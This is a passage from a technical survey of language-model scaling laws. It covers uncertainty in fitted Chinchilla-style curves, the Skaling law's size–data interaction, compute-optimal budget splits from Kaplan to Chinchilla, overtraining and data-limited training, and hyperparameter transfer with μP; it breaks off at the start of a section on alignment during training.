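Mlodozeniec and Frei found that curves that fit the same training runs about equally well can give very different predictions at larger scale. They took four published ladders, including the one for Meta's Llama 3, and fitted the Chinchilla law to each in the standard way, from 3,125 starting points. They then searched for other values of the law's five constants that fit the same runs at least as well. From these they picked the curves with the highest and lowest predicted loss at 300 times the ladder's largest compute, for models with 20 tokens per parameter. Depending on the ladder, reaching the same loss would take between 14 and 146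 times as much compute under the highest curve as under the lowest.

Some of this spread comes from poor optimization. The standard fits had scores between 2 and 180 percent above the lowest possible, so many other curves could score as well. Adding starting points usually narrowed the range but doesn't always improve the fit. On the Llama 3 ladder, 32 starting points gave a better fit than 3,125.

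Even perfect optimization would not remove the problem. On an artificial ladder, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that both scored within 1 percent of the best possible score but implied compute figures that differed by a factor of 74.6. Leo Breiman called this kind of result the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime.

Their remedy is an algorithm called branch and bound. It divides the possible values of the constants into boxes and calculates, for each box, a score that no point inside can beat. If that score is more than 1 percent worse than the best fit found so far, the algorithm discards the box. The remaining boxes contain every near-best fit, so an engineer can report the full range of predictions from those fits instead of one number. This guarantee covers only curves of the assumed form whose constants lie within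 limits set in advance, and it doesn't establish that the true curve has that form. The range also isn't a confidence interval, because the 1 percent margin isn't directly related to the noise in the runs.

How can fits be this ambiguous if Delphi's forecast was within 0.2 percent? Much of the apparent conflict comes from measuring one error in loss and the other in compute. Suppose the loss is r above the floor and falls toward it with an exponent b in compute. Lowering the loss by a further δ then takes

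(r/(r − δ))^(1/b)

times as much compute. The exponent is small, so 1/b is large, and a modest δ becomes a big factor. If δ is as large as r, no amount of compute is enough.

The SK-Grid constants give a predicted loss of 2.00, which is 0.25 above the floor, for a model with 50 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. That training run would use 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, 300 times the compute of the largest run in the grid. The exponent in compute is about 0.16.

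| Difference in loss | As a share of the loss | Equivalent factor in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 nats | 0.2% | 1.1 |
| 0.020 nats | 1% | 1.7 |
| 0.087 nats | 4.4% | 14 |
| 0.139 nats | 6.9% | 146 |

On this curve, a 146-fold disagreement about compute corresponds to a 7 percent disagreement about loss. The two numbers matter for different decisions. A company that only wants to check whether a run is healthy can tolerate a 1 percent error in the loss. With the same error, a company deciding how much compute to buy to reach a certain loss could buy nearly twice what it needs, or little more than half.

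Even after the change of units, 4 to 7 percent is more than 20 times Delphi's error. The gap remains because Mlodozeniec and Frei measured the distance between the two most extreme curves, while a forecaster publishes one curve, which may well be near the truth. A successful forecast shows that this team's choice was good for this recipe at this scale, but not that the data forced the choice or that another competent team would have made it.

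For example, Li and Liu fitted a standard Chinchilla law to the same 81 small Delphi runs that the Marin team used for its own forecast. Their law missed the seven larger runs by 0.149 nats on average, about eight times the Marin team's error, because the two teams used the data differently.

Forecasts are probably also more accurate when the formula only has to cover a single recipe. OpenAI's law, with three constants, and the official law for the Hero Run, with two, both work this way and predict loss from compute alone. Videau and colleagues tested this approach on Farseer, a grid of 404 runs published by another group. They fitted a separate power law in compute for each ratio of tokens to parameters, and predicted the most expensive runs from the cheaper ones with an average error of 0.99 percent. A single Chinchilla law fitted to all the ratios had an average error of 2.34 percent.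 The simpler laws can't predict loss at an untried ratio, but a forecast of one planned run doesn't require that.

### When size and data interact

Videau and colleagues traced the Chinchilla law's larger error on that test to the way the law adds a term for model size to a term for data. Adding the terms implies that the benefit of a larger model doesn't depend on how much data it sees. With the SK-Grid constants, going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the predicted loss by 0.236 nats, whether the model is trained on 20 billion or 200 billion tokens.

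This is false for the runs they examined. They estimated from neighboring runs how the benefit of extra parameters changes as data increases. Under any additive law, this change must be zero. In the Farseer grid it was nonzero throughout, and mostly the benefit grew with more data. Accordingly, the Chinchilla law was accurate in the middle of the grid and off by several percent in the corners, where a model was very large or very small for its data.

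Their correction, the Skaling law, adds one constant:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

This is the Chinchilla law when k = 1, but for any other k the two terms interact, much as in Kaplan and colleagues' formula. The best k on SK-Grid was 0.31. With the constants fitted there, making the model ten times larger lowers the loss by 0.164 nats at 20 billion tokens and by 0.298 nats at 200 billion.

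For the 1-billion-parameter model in the worked example, the Skaling law gives a loss of 2.643 and the Chinchilla law gives 2.640, so checking the laws against that model alone would give an engineer no reason to prefer either. For the 10-billion-parameter model, they give 2.07 and 2.17. By the Chinchilla law, closing that gap would take five times as much compute.

Tests on held-out runs favor the Skaling law, though not equally everywhere. These are the average errors in percent:

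| Held-out runs | SK-Grid, Chinchilla | SK-Grid, Skaling | Farseer, Chinchilla | Farseer, Skaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the range of the fit | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Larger models | 0.83 | 0.39 | 1.48 | 0.47 |
| More data | 1.44 | 0.58 | 1.98 | 0.88 |
| Far beyond the range in both | 5.17 | 0.70 | 2.46 | 2.31 |

The largest improvement, from 5.17 to 0.70 percent, is based on only three runs. The seven comparable Farseer runs showed hardly any improvement. The gain also mostly disappeared on both DeepMind's original Chinchilla measurements and a grid of models trained on code, where k was between 0.77 and 0.90, close to the additive case.

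Extra constants alone don't explain the better predictions. The Farseer group's own law has nine constants, but in most of these tests it did worse than the Skaling law, which has six, possibly because it is harder to fit. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with different architectures. Their law, which also has the exponent k, missed the best loss at each model size and budget by 0.13 percent for Qwen3.5 and 0.11 percent for OLMo3, compared with 0.48 and 0.62 percent for the additive version. This is weaker evidence than the held-out tests, because Wang and colleagues had fitted both versions to those same losses.

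The interaction also makes small runs more useful. An engineer can train small models on a wide range of data and larger models on very little data, and skip the runs where both are large, which use the most compute. On SK-Grid this cut the compute for the fit to about a fifth. The Skaling law's predictions for the three distant runs were then off by 1.15 percent, and the Chinchilla law's by 14.63 percent.

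### What the constants leave unexplained

The values of the fitted exponents depend on the formula, so it is doubtful that they are facts about learning that a theory ought to derive. On SK-Grid, α is 0.34 in the Chinchilla law and 0.73 in the Skaling law. Even after allowing for k, the extra loss from limited size falls with an exponent of 0.34 in the first and 0.73 × 0.31 = 0.23 in the second. A theory that derived 0.34 from first principles would match the Chinchilla law but contradict the Skaling law, which describes the data more accurately.

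The irreducible loss, E, has the same problem. If E is the entropy of text, it can't depend on which curve is fitted to the losses. Yet when k is free to vary, E drops from 1.75 to 1.14 on SK-Grid and from 0.45 to 0.03 on Farseer. The last value would make text almost perfectly predictable, which Videau and colleagues don't believe. None of their runs comes near the scale where the loss levels off, so the data can't distinguish a real floor from a term that is still falling slowly. The forecasts can still be accurate, because errors in the floor and the exponent can cancel out over a considerable range of scales, but the fits give little support to the usual interpretation of E.

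The fits also do not explain why size and data interact strongly in some grids and weakly in others. An engineer starting on a new kind of data has to measure k again.

The formulas also don't specify the range over which they hold. With 100,000 training tokens, the Chinchilla law for SK-Grid gives a loss above 20 nats, although guessing uniformly over a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens would give a loss of only 11.8. Hestness and colleagues had already described such a region in 2017, where a model has too little data to do better than guessing and the power law doesn't yet apply. A large model trained for many passes over a small dataset can also start to memorize it, which raises its loss on new text, but both laws imply that adding parameters always lowers the loss.

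## Recipes for splitting a compute budget between model and data

A compute-optimal recipe splits a fixed amount of training compute between model size and data to get the lowest loss. Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so doubling the model on a fixed budget means halving the data. A model that is too small can't make full use of the data, while a larger one may use up the budget before it has trained on enough data. A scaling law for loss is enough to find the best split. OpenAI published one such split in 2020, and DeepMind published a very different one in 2022.

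### Deriving the best split

The derivation takes only a few lines, which *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) sets out in full. Start from the Chinchilla law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. With C fixed, D = C/(6N), and the loss depends on N alone:

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β.

As the model grows, the second term falls and the third rises. At the minimum the derivative is zero, and multiplying it by N gives

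αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

So if α and β are similar, about half of the loss above the floor should come from the limited model and half from the limited data. Solving for N and D gives

N_opt = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D_opt = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)),

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). The exponent for the model has the data's β on top. If loss falls quickly with data, a little more data goes a long way, and most of a budget increase should go to the model. With equal exponents, both grow as the square root of compute, so a hundredfold budget pays for a model ten times as large and ten times as much data. The extra exponent k in the Skaling law makes no difference to the algebra, because the split that minimizes a sum also minimizes any positive power of it.

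One example is the budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs that DeepMind spent on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658 from DeepMind's runs. The exponent for N is then 0.3658/0.7136, or 0.513, and G is about 0.12. For this budget, the best model has 72 billion parameters and trains on 1.33 trillion tokens, about 18 per parameter. The size term is 0.081 and the data term is 0.077, for a predicted loss of 1.974.

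At a fixed compute budget, loss changes little near the best model size. A model twice as large as the best one, trained on half the data, would have a loss only 0.005 nats higher, equivalent to wasting 16 percent of the budget. A model four times too large would waste about half the budget.

### Kaplan's advice and DeepMind's test

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew with compute C as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27. By this rule, an engineer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much data. They reasoned that larger models reach a given loss after fewer tokens, so the best use of compute is to train a very large model and stop well before the loss levels off. Developers mostly followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, and all three trained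 on 270 to 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revisited the question with more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained each model size four times, with learning-rate schedules of different lengths. At 1,500 levels of compute they looked up which run had the lowest loss, and fitted a power law to the sizes of the winners. The exponent for N was 0.50.
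- They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and trained models of many sizes at each. Plotted against the logarithm of model size, the losses at one budget form a valley, called an IsoFLOP curve. They fitted a parabola to each valley and a power law to the lowest points. The exponent was 0.49.
- They fitted the five constants of the Chinchilla law to all the final losses and calculated the optimum from the formula. The exponent was 0.46.

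An exponent near 0.5 means that model and data should grow about equally. The gap between 0.73 and 0.5 sounds modest, but it becomes enormous over several powers of ten. Here is what the different rules imply for Gopher's budget:

| | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' fit, extended | 800 billion | 120 billion | 0.15 |
| Gopher itself | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
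| Hoffmann and colleagues, first method | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 22 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, third method | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues' constants | 72 billion | 1.33 trillion | 18 |

DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 percent against Gopher's 60.0 and did better in 51 of the subjects.

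This did test the forecast, but imperfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues had also switched to the AdamW optimizer, which they found improved the loss, and had slightly changed the tokenizer and the mix of data. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text as Gopher, so its training data may have included more of the test material. A single large run also can't confirm an exponent. Chinchilla's results showed that Gopher was much too large, but a model with 40 or 100 billion parameters might have done about as well as Chinchilla.

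A run with the optimal split between model and data would have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute, according to Besiroglu and colleagues' constants. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching from Kaplan's rule to DeepMind's was equivalent to having 1.75 times the compute for models the size of GPT-2 and 4 times for models the size of PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters.

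### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had set the rate to decay over about 130 billion tokens in every run, so a loss measured partway through was higher than it would have been if the schedule had ended at that point. Experiments have since contradicted this explanation, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives a version of it.

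Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and then changed one thing at a time until they got DeepMind's. They used more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 to 901 million parameters. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a dataset of web text:

| Setup | Exponent for N | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
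|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup, reproduced | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Counting the last layer | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup for small models | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

Kaplan and colleagues' compute count left out the last layer of the language model, which turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This omission understates the compute by about 10 percent for the larger models in this study and by about 90 percent for the smallest. The best models at low budgets therefore look smaller than they are, and the fitted line of best model size against compute budget is too steep.

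The warmup had a similar effect. Kaplan's warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens. For some small models, that is more than the best number of tokens for the whole training run, so they had to train for too long just to finish the warmup. Porian and colleagues replaced it with a warmup of one token per parameter.

The last problem was the batch size. With about 524,000 tokens in each batch, a small model trained on its best budget took only a few hundred steps. When Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one of AdamW's averaging constants for each model size, the exponent fell to 0.497. They kept the learning rate constant during each run, so the decay schedule can't explain the difference between the two studies. Decay lowers the loss but has little effect on the best split.

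In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song explained most of the difference between the two laws with algebra. They rewrote the Chinchilla law in terms of non-embedding parameters and simulated 20 models covering Kaplan's range of sizes. A power law fitted to the simulated runs had an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used, even though the law behind the simulation has an exponent near 0.5. The embedding accounts for half of all parameters in a model with about 10 million others, but almost none in a very large model. Without the embedding parameters, the true relation is a curve, and Kaplan's power law approximates one stretch of it with a straight line. They also trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embedding.

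Pearce and Song attribute more of the gap to counting than Porian and colleagues do, partly because they set out to explain different numbers. Kaplan and colleagues' raw exponent was 0.88, which fell to 0.73 after they corrected for batch size. Pearce and Song explained the 0.73, while Porian and colleagues started from 0.88 and had more to account for.

A fitted rule depends on whatever the experimenters held fixed. Kaplan and colleagues left warmup and batch size out of their rule, but their raw exponent of 0.88 depended on both. They corrected for batch size, which lowered the exponent to 0.73, but this value still depended on the warmup. They could not have detected this from the quality of the fit. In Porian and colleagues' reproduction, the line with the wrong exponent explained 99.9 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the best model size, slightly more than the line with the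 right one.

Kaplan and colleagues got the wrong exponent because the distortions in their results varied with model size. If they had undercounted every model by 30 percent, the exponent would have been correct and only the coefficient would have been off. But the uncounted layers, the long warmup and the large batches all affected small models most and large ones hardly at all. This changed the slope of the fitted line, so its recommendations got worse the further anyone extrapolated it.

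### Checking the rule of twenty

Many engineers remember the DeepMind result as a rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The constants from DeepMind's third method instead imply some 60 to 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale. To investigate the mismatch, Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data from DeepMind's chart, reading the size and compute of 240 runs from the positions of the points and the losses from their colors.

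Besiroglu and colleagues found that the published constants fitted these runs poorly, for two reasons. DeepMind's optimizer had stopped too early because the team averaged the fitting score over runs instead of summing it. DeepMind's paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a run of 100 billion tokens. The early stopping also explained the oddly narrow confidence interval for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would take about 600,000 runs, and DeepMind probably had fewer than 500. Their own fit gave an exponent of 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02, and about 20 tokens per parameter, so all three methods now agree.

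The faulty constants would have done little harm. Under the corrected law, a 40-billion-parameter model trained on Gopher's budget has a loss only 0.003 nats above the minimum for that budget. The loss curve is so flat near its minimum that moderate errors in model size raise the loss very little, but this flatness also makes the exact minimum hard to locate.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also found that all 50 model sizes in DeepMind's table differ from the sizes a standard formula gives for the same architectures, by 7.4 percent on average and by as much as 15.2 percent. But refitting the law with either set of sizes, or with a third, still gives about 20 tokens per parameter.

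They then deliberately distorted the model sizes. Multiplying every size by a constant changed the best ratio of tokens to parameters, but the new ratio was the same at every budget. Adding a constant to every size, or exaggerating the differences between small and large models, made the best ratio change as the budget grew. Leaving out the embedding parameters is roughly an error of this second kind. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that engineers can still rely on DeepMind's guidance. Their tests support this for mistakes in counting parameters, but the tests reused DeepMind's training runs, so they don't show whether the same ratio is best for another dataset or architecture. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, found that better data calls for fewer tokens per parameter.

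The second method, which fits parabolas, is probably the most widely used of the three, but it has its own bias. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to noise-free artificial losses and still got the wrong answer. An IsoFLOP valley is symmetric only if α equals β. Otherwise one side is steeper, and the lowest point of the fitted parabola lies slightly away from the true minimum. For DeepMind's published constants, the error in the coefficient is small, at 0.3 percent if the models range from half to twice the best size and 4.1 percent if they range from a sixteenth to sixteen times. The exponent is unaffected because the shift is the same at every budget.

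A worse error arises when the sizes an engineer tries aren't centered on the best one, which nobody knows beforehand. If the center drifts as budgets grow, the fitted exponent changes too. Published IsoFLOP curves, including those for Meta's Llama 3, show signs of this. Czech and colleagues estimate that for the largest Llama 3 model, fitting parabolas gave a token count about 60 percent higher than fitting the Chinchilla law directly. If the direct fit is right, the error wasted 6.5 percent of the compute, or about $1.4 million, with a 90 percent interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million. The two methods agreed once the off-center and nearly flat parts of the data were removed.

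One recommended method is to fit the Chinchilla law directly, which removes the bias that comes from fitting parabolas but assumes that the law has the right form. The fit is easier if the computer searches over only two of the law's five constants, α and β. For any given values of these two, the other three enter the formula linearly and have an exact least-squares solution.

### Models trained past the optimum

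Even when estimated perfectly, the optimal split only minimizes loss for a given training budget. It doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterward, which most designers also care about. A model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOPs to read or generate one token, so a company with many users would rather train a smaller model for longer, which engineers call overtraining.

Developers now normally train small models on far more tokens per parameter than the DeepMind ratio. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) collected the parameter and token counts of 257 base models (models before any fine-tuning). Among dense models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, the median was 1,040 tokens per parameter, about 50 times the DeepMind ratio. According to Czech and colleagues, developers still often train the largest model of a family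 near the optimum.

An 8-billion-parameter model with that median ratio trains on 8.3 trillion tokens. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the Chinchilla law predicts a loss of 2.03, the same as for a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters and 580 billion tokens. The smaller model takes 3.8 times as much compute to train but about a quarter as much to run, so its total compute is lower after about 6.5 trillion tokens of use. This calculation is rough because it applies the law far from the ratios used in most of DeepMind's runs, and the law is less accurate for models that are very small for their data.

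Scaling laws can also be fitted for overtrained models, which are trained on more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. At each fixed ratio, the loss above the floor fell as a power of compute, and the exponent was nearly the same across ratios. This let them predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens from five small runs that used 300 times less compute in total.

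The best split changes again when people sample a model many times on the same problem. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fixed the compute for answering as well as for training. At 140 billion FLOPs per token, a 70-billion-parameter model gets one attempt and a 7-billion-parameter model gets ten. If the small model solves a problem with probability 0.1, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The large model would need the same success rate on its single attempt to match it.

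Roberts and colleagues fitted laws for this case to 106 models with up to 901 million parameters, on eight simple tasks. The best models were far smaller and more overtrained than DeepMind's rule implies, and new models they trained in the predicted region beat the compute-optimal ones. However, their measure counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct. That suits tasks where a program can check the answers, as in much of programming, but it overstates how well small models do when someone has to pick out the right answer.

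### Training with limited data

The derivation also assumes that an engineer can always get more fresh text. Hoffmann and colleagues project that a compute-optimal model with one trillion parameters needs 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters needs 216 trillion. When good text runs out, developers train on the same text several times, and D can then mean either the tokens processed or the distinct tokens available.

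Huang and colleagues extend an earlier law by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues in which each pass over the data is worth less than the one before. With U distinct tokens and R passes, the model learns as much as it would from

U·[1 + R*·(1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))]

fresh tokens, where R* is a constant that sets how slowly repeats lose their value. In their fit R* is larger when there is more distinct text per parameter. For a 1-billion-parameter model with 20 billion distinct tokens it comes to about 7. Four passes are then worth about 69 billion fresh tokens, nearly as good as the 80 billion the model processed, but no number of passes is worth more than about 160 billion. Huang and colleagues fitted the law to models of 60 to 271 million parameters, and it predicted the losses of 778-million-parameter models to within 0.3 percent.

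As the value of further passes over the data runs out, more of the compute should go into a larger model, but a model that is very large for its data memorizes it. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) add a term for this, c·N^γ/D^δ, where N is model size and D counts only distinct examples. The term rises with N, so for any finite dataset, increasing model size beyond some point makes the model worse, even with unlimited compute. They compared their law with five others on nine sets of runs, holding out either the runs with the most compute or those with the most data. Theirs had the lowest median error in 16 of the 18 comparisons.

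Bryant and Liu also include the cost of data. If data is free, their best split is the same as DeepMind's. As data gets more expensive, the best plan shifts toward a smaller dataset and more passes over it. This matters most outside language modeling, for example in medical imaging, where experts have to label every example, or in physics, where each example may require an expensive simulation. Engineers in these fields can't reuse the constants from language models and have to fit the law again.

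## Maximal-update parameterization: carrying settings from small models to large ones

A scaling ladder gives a fair comparison only if every model on it has suitable settings. Porian and colleagues could tune each model size separately, but doing that for the largest models would take too much compute. Maximal-update parameterization, or μP, lets engineers tune a narrow model instead. It is a set of rules for changing initial weights and learning rates with width, so that the best settings for the narrow model are also the best for a wide one. Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived it from the mathematics of infinitely wide networks.

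### The best learning rate moves with width

In standard parameterization (SP), the initial weights are random with variance 1/n, where n is the width, and all layers share one learning rate. This variance keeps activations, the numbers that layers pass to one another, at about the same size in narrow and wide models, but only at the start of training.

Hou, Graham and Yurtsever (2026), in *Weight Scale Rebalancing*, trained image classifiers of width 128, 192 and 256 in the ordinary way, trying five learning rates and six weight decays on each. The best learning rate differed by a factor of ten across these widths, although the widths differed by only a factor of two. Neighboring learning rates in the grid were about a factor of three apart, so the true shift could be much smaller. The best rate kept falling in wider models, up to width 1,024, and rates that suited narrow models made training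 collapse in these wider ones.

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) point out in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* that the loss rises slowly when the learning rate is too low and sharply when it is too high. An engineer who copies a small model's learning rate to a large one sets it too high, which is the more harmful error.

### How one update changes a layer's output

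Consider one output y of a hidden layer, before any nonlinear function. It is a weighted sum of the layer's n inputs:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

At the start of training, the weights are independent of the inputs, so the terms have random signs and mostly cancel. A sum of n such terms is about √n times as large as one of them. Each weight is about 1/√n in size, so y is about 1 at any width.

Training changes this. The gradient for weight wⱼ is g·xⱼ, where g is the derivative of the loss with respect to y. Adam, the part of AdamW that sets the steps, moves every weight by about η however small its gradient is. In the simplest case, with one training example and steps of exactly η, each weight changes by −η·sign(g)·sign(xⱼ). For the same input, the output then changes by

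Δy = −η·sign(g)·(|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|).

Every term in the bracket is positive, so the change grows in proportion to n. If the inputs have an average size of 0.8 and η is 0.001, one step moves the output by 0.2 at width 256 and by 3.3 at width 4,096. The output is only about 1, so the step at width 4,096 is far too big. Making η proportional to 1/n keeps the change the same at every width.

The exponent in this rule depends on alignment, the degree to which the update points in the same direction as the inputs. If the signs of the update were unrelated to the inputs, the terms would cancel as they did at the start, and the change would grow only as √n. The learning rate would then have to fall by a factor of 4 instead of 16 when the width increases from 256 to 4,096.

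The embedding is different because it is a lookup table. Each number in a token's list is a single table entry, with no sum over n terms, so a step of η changes it by η at any width. The embedding's learning rate can therefore stay the same. LayerNorm normalizes the activations and then multiplies each by its own learned factor, and that multiplication doesn't sum over the width either.

The last layer sums over n terms, so its learning rate also falls as 1/n. Training changes the activations that reach this layer, and those changes may line up with its initial weights. If they do, n terms of size 1/√n add up to √n, so μP starts these weights at size 1/n, a variance of 1/n². Similar reasoning applies to attention, where the score between two tokens is a sum of d products and d is the size of each attention head. SP divides the score by √d, which is right if the two tokens' lists of numbers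 are unrelated, while μP divides it by d, on the assumption that the lists become aligned in training.

Kalra and Barkeshli write both schemes in a common form, in which they differ in four ways:

| | SP | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding learning rate | ∝ 1/n | the same at every width |
| Initial variance of the last layer | ∝ 1/n | ∝ 1/n² |
| LayerNorm learning rate | ∝ 1/n | the same at every width |
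| Attention scores divided by | √d | d |

The table omits the hidden layers because both schemes treat them the same way. Kalra and Barkeshli scale SP's single learning rate as 1/n, which suits the hidden layers but also slows the embedding's learning. Other researchers define SP without this factor, which makes the hidden-layer learning rate a fifth difference between the schemes.

Yang and Hu originally asked what a network learns as its width goes to infinity. Lavie and colleagues explain that in one well-known limit, the parameters barely move and the network's internal representations stay at their random starting values. In the standard parameterization (SP) limit, the activations blow up. Yang and Hu identified μP as the one parameterization that avoids both problems, at first for plain gradient descent. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*,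 Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) describe the practical hope that two finite models close to the same infinite limit will behave alike and so share their best settings.

### From width 256 to width 4,096

Suppose an engineer has tuned a model of width 256 and settled on a learning rate of 0.008 and a weight decay of 0.1. The large model is 16 times as wide and has attention heads of the same size. These are the settings to use:

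| | Width 256 | Width 4,096, SP | Width 4,096, μP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-layer learning rate | 0.008 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Embedding learning rate | 0.008 | 0.0005 | 0.008 |
| Hidden-layer weight decay | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Typical initial weight, hidden layers | 0.063 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Typical initial weight, last layer | 0.063 | 0.016 | 0.004 |

Weight decay goes up because the usual software multiplies it by the learning rate. Raising it 16-fold keeps the product of the two at 0.0008.

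The best-known early test of μP covered the same jump in width. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a proxy with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The tuning took about 7 percent of the compute used for the large pretraining run, and the model did better than the published GPT-3 of that size. The result shows that the settings were good, but showing that they were the best for the large model would have required a search at full size.

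Many developers have since adopted some version of the method. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, list several openly documented language models that used it and note that Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4.

### Depth, batch size and training length

Width is only one of the things that change between a small run and a large one. Mlodozeniec and colleagues, at Apple, extended the rules to three others in a scheme they call Complete(d)P, which builds on an earlier one called CompleteP. These are the main rules when an engineer multiplies one quantity by κ and leaves the others alone:

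| Multiplied by κ | Learning rate | Weight decay | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | ÷ κ in hidden and last layers | × κ in the same layers | Initial variance ÷ κ in hidden layers, ÷ κ² in the last |
| Depth | × κ^(α−1) in hidden layers | Unchanged | Each block's contribution × κ^(−α) |
| Batch size | × √κ | × √κ | AdamW averages over fewer steps |
| Training tokens | ÷ √κ | ÷ √κ | AdamW averages over more steps |

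A transformer adds each block's output to a running total, so each block has to contribute less in a deeper model. The depth rule reduces each block's contribution in proportion to the depth raised to a power α, and theory allows any α from ½ to 1. When a model is made four times as deep, α = 1 cuts each block's contribution to a quarter and leaves the learning rate unchanged, while α = ½ halves both. The CompleteP paper reported that transfer got worse at α = ½. Mlodozeniec and colleagues later found that the learning rate transferred at both ½ and 1, and that their largest model did slightly better at ½. Experiments have not yet settled which exponent is best.

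The rules for batch size and training length both follow from counting steps. With small batches, noise dominates the gradient, so successive steps point in nearly random directions, and k steps of size η move a weight by about η√k. A batch four times as large leaves a quarter as many steps for the same data, so η has to double to move the weight as far. The total weight decay in a run is proportional to ηλk, where λ is the weight-decay setting, so λ has to double too. For a run with four times as many steps, halving η and λ keeps both quantities fixed.

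Suppose the model of width 4,096 in the example also uses batches eight times as large and trains on 128 times as many tokens, so its run has 16 times as many steps. Multiplying by √(8/128), or ¼, lowers the hidden-layer learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.000125, the embedding's from 0.008 to 0.002, and the hidden-layer weight decay from 1.6 to 0.4.

These rules are supported by different kinds of evidence. Mlodozeniec and colleagues derived the batch-size rule from the mathematical limit in which steps become infinitely small. For training length, they noticed that the best learning rate fell roughly as 1/√κ, proposed that the distance traveled should stay fixed, and checked this in further runs. Another group fitted an exponent directly and got values between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on model size, a range compatible with ½ but too wide to confirm it. The Apple experiments used only one dataset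 and one learning-rate schedule, a cosine curve, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues warn that the training-length rule might not be the best one if the schedule can also change.

### What the derivation assumes

Kalra and Barkeshli list three assumptions behind μP:

- The number of training steps stays fixed as the width goes to infinity.
- Updates align fully with the activations they act on.
- The dataset stays the same size as the model grows.

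None of these describes how people train large language models. In real runs, the number of training steps is much larger than the network's width. Under a compute-optimal recipe, data grows in proportion to parameters, and parameters grow with the square of width, so going from width 256 to 4,096 at fixed depth means training on 256 times as many tokens. The derivation also leaves out learning-rate warmup, and Kalra and Barkeshli found that transfer depends on it.

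Even if all three assumptions hold, the derivation shows only that one base learning rate produces activation changes of the same size at every width. Kosson and colleagues call the further step, that the best learning rate at one width is also best at another, a heuristic without guarantees, and theorists have since tried to justify it.

A derivation from false assumptions can still be useful if its answer depends only weakly on them, as when physicists ignore air resistance and get good answers. Here the exponent depends directly on the alignment assumption, with full alignment giving 1/n and no alignment giving 1/√n. It therefore matters how aligned the updates of a real network are.

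### Alignment holds only early in training

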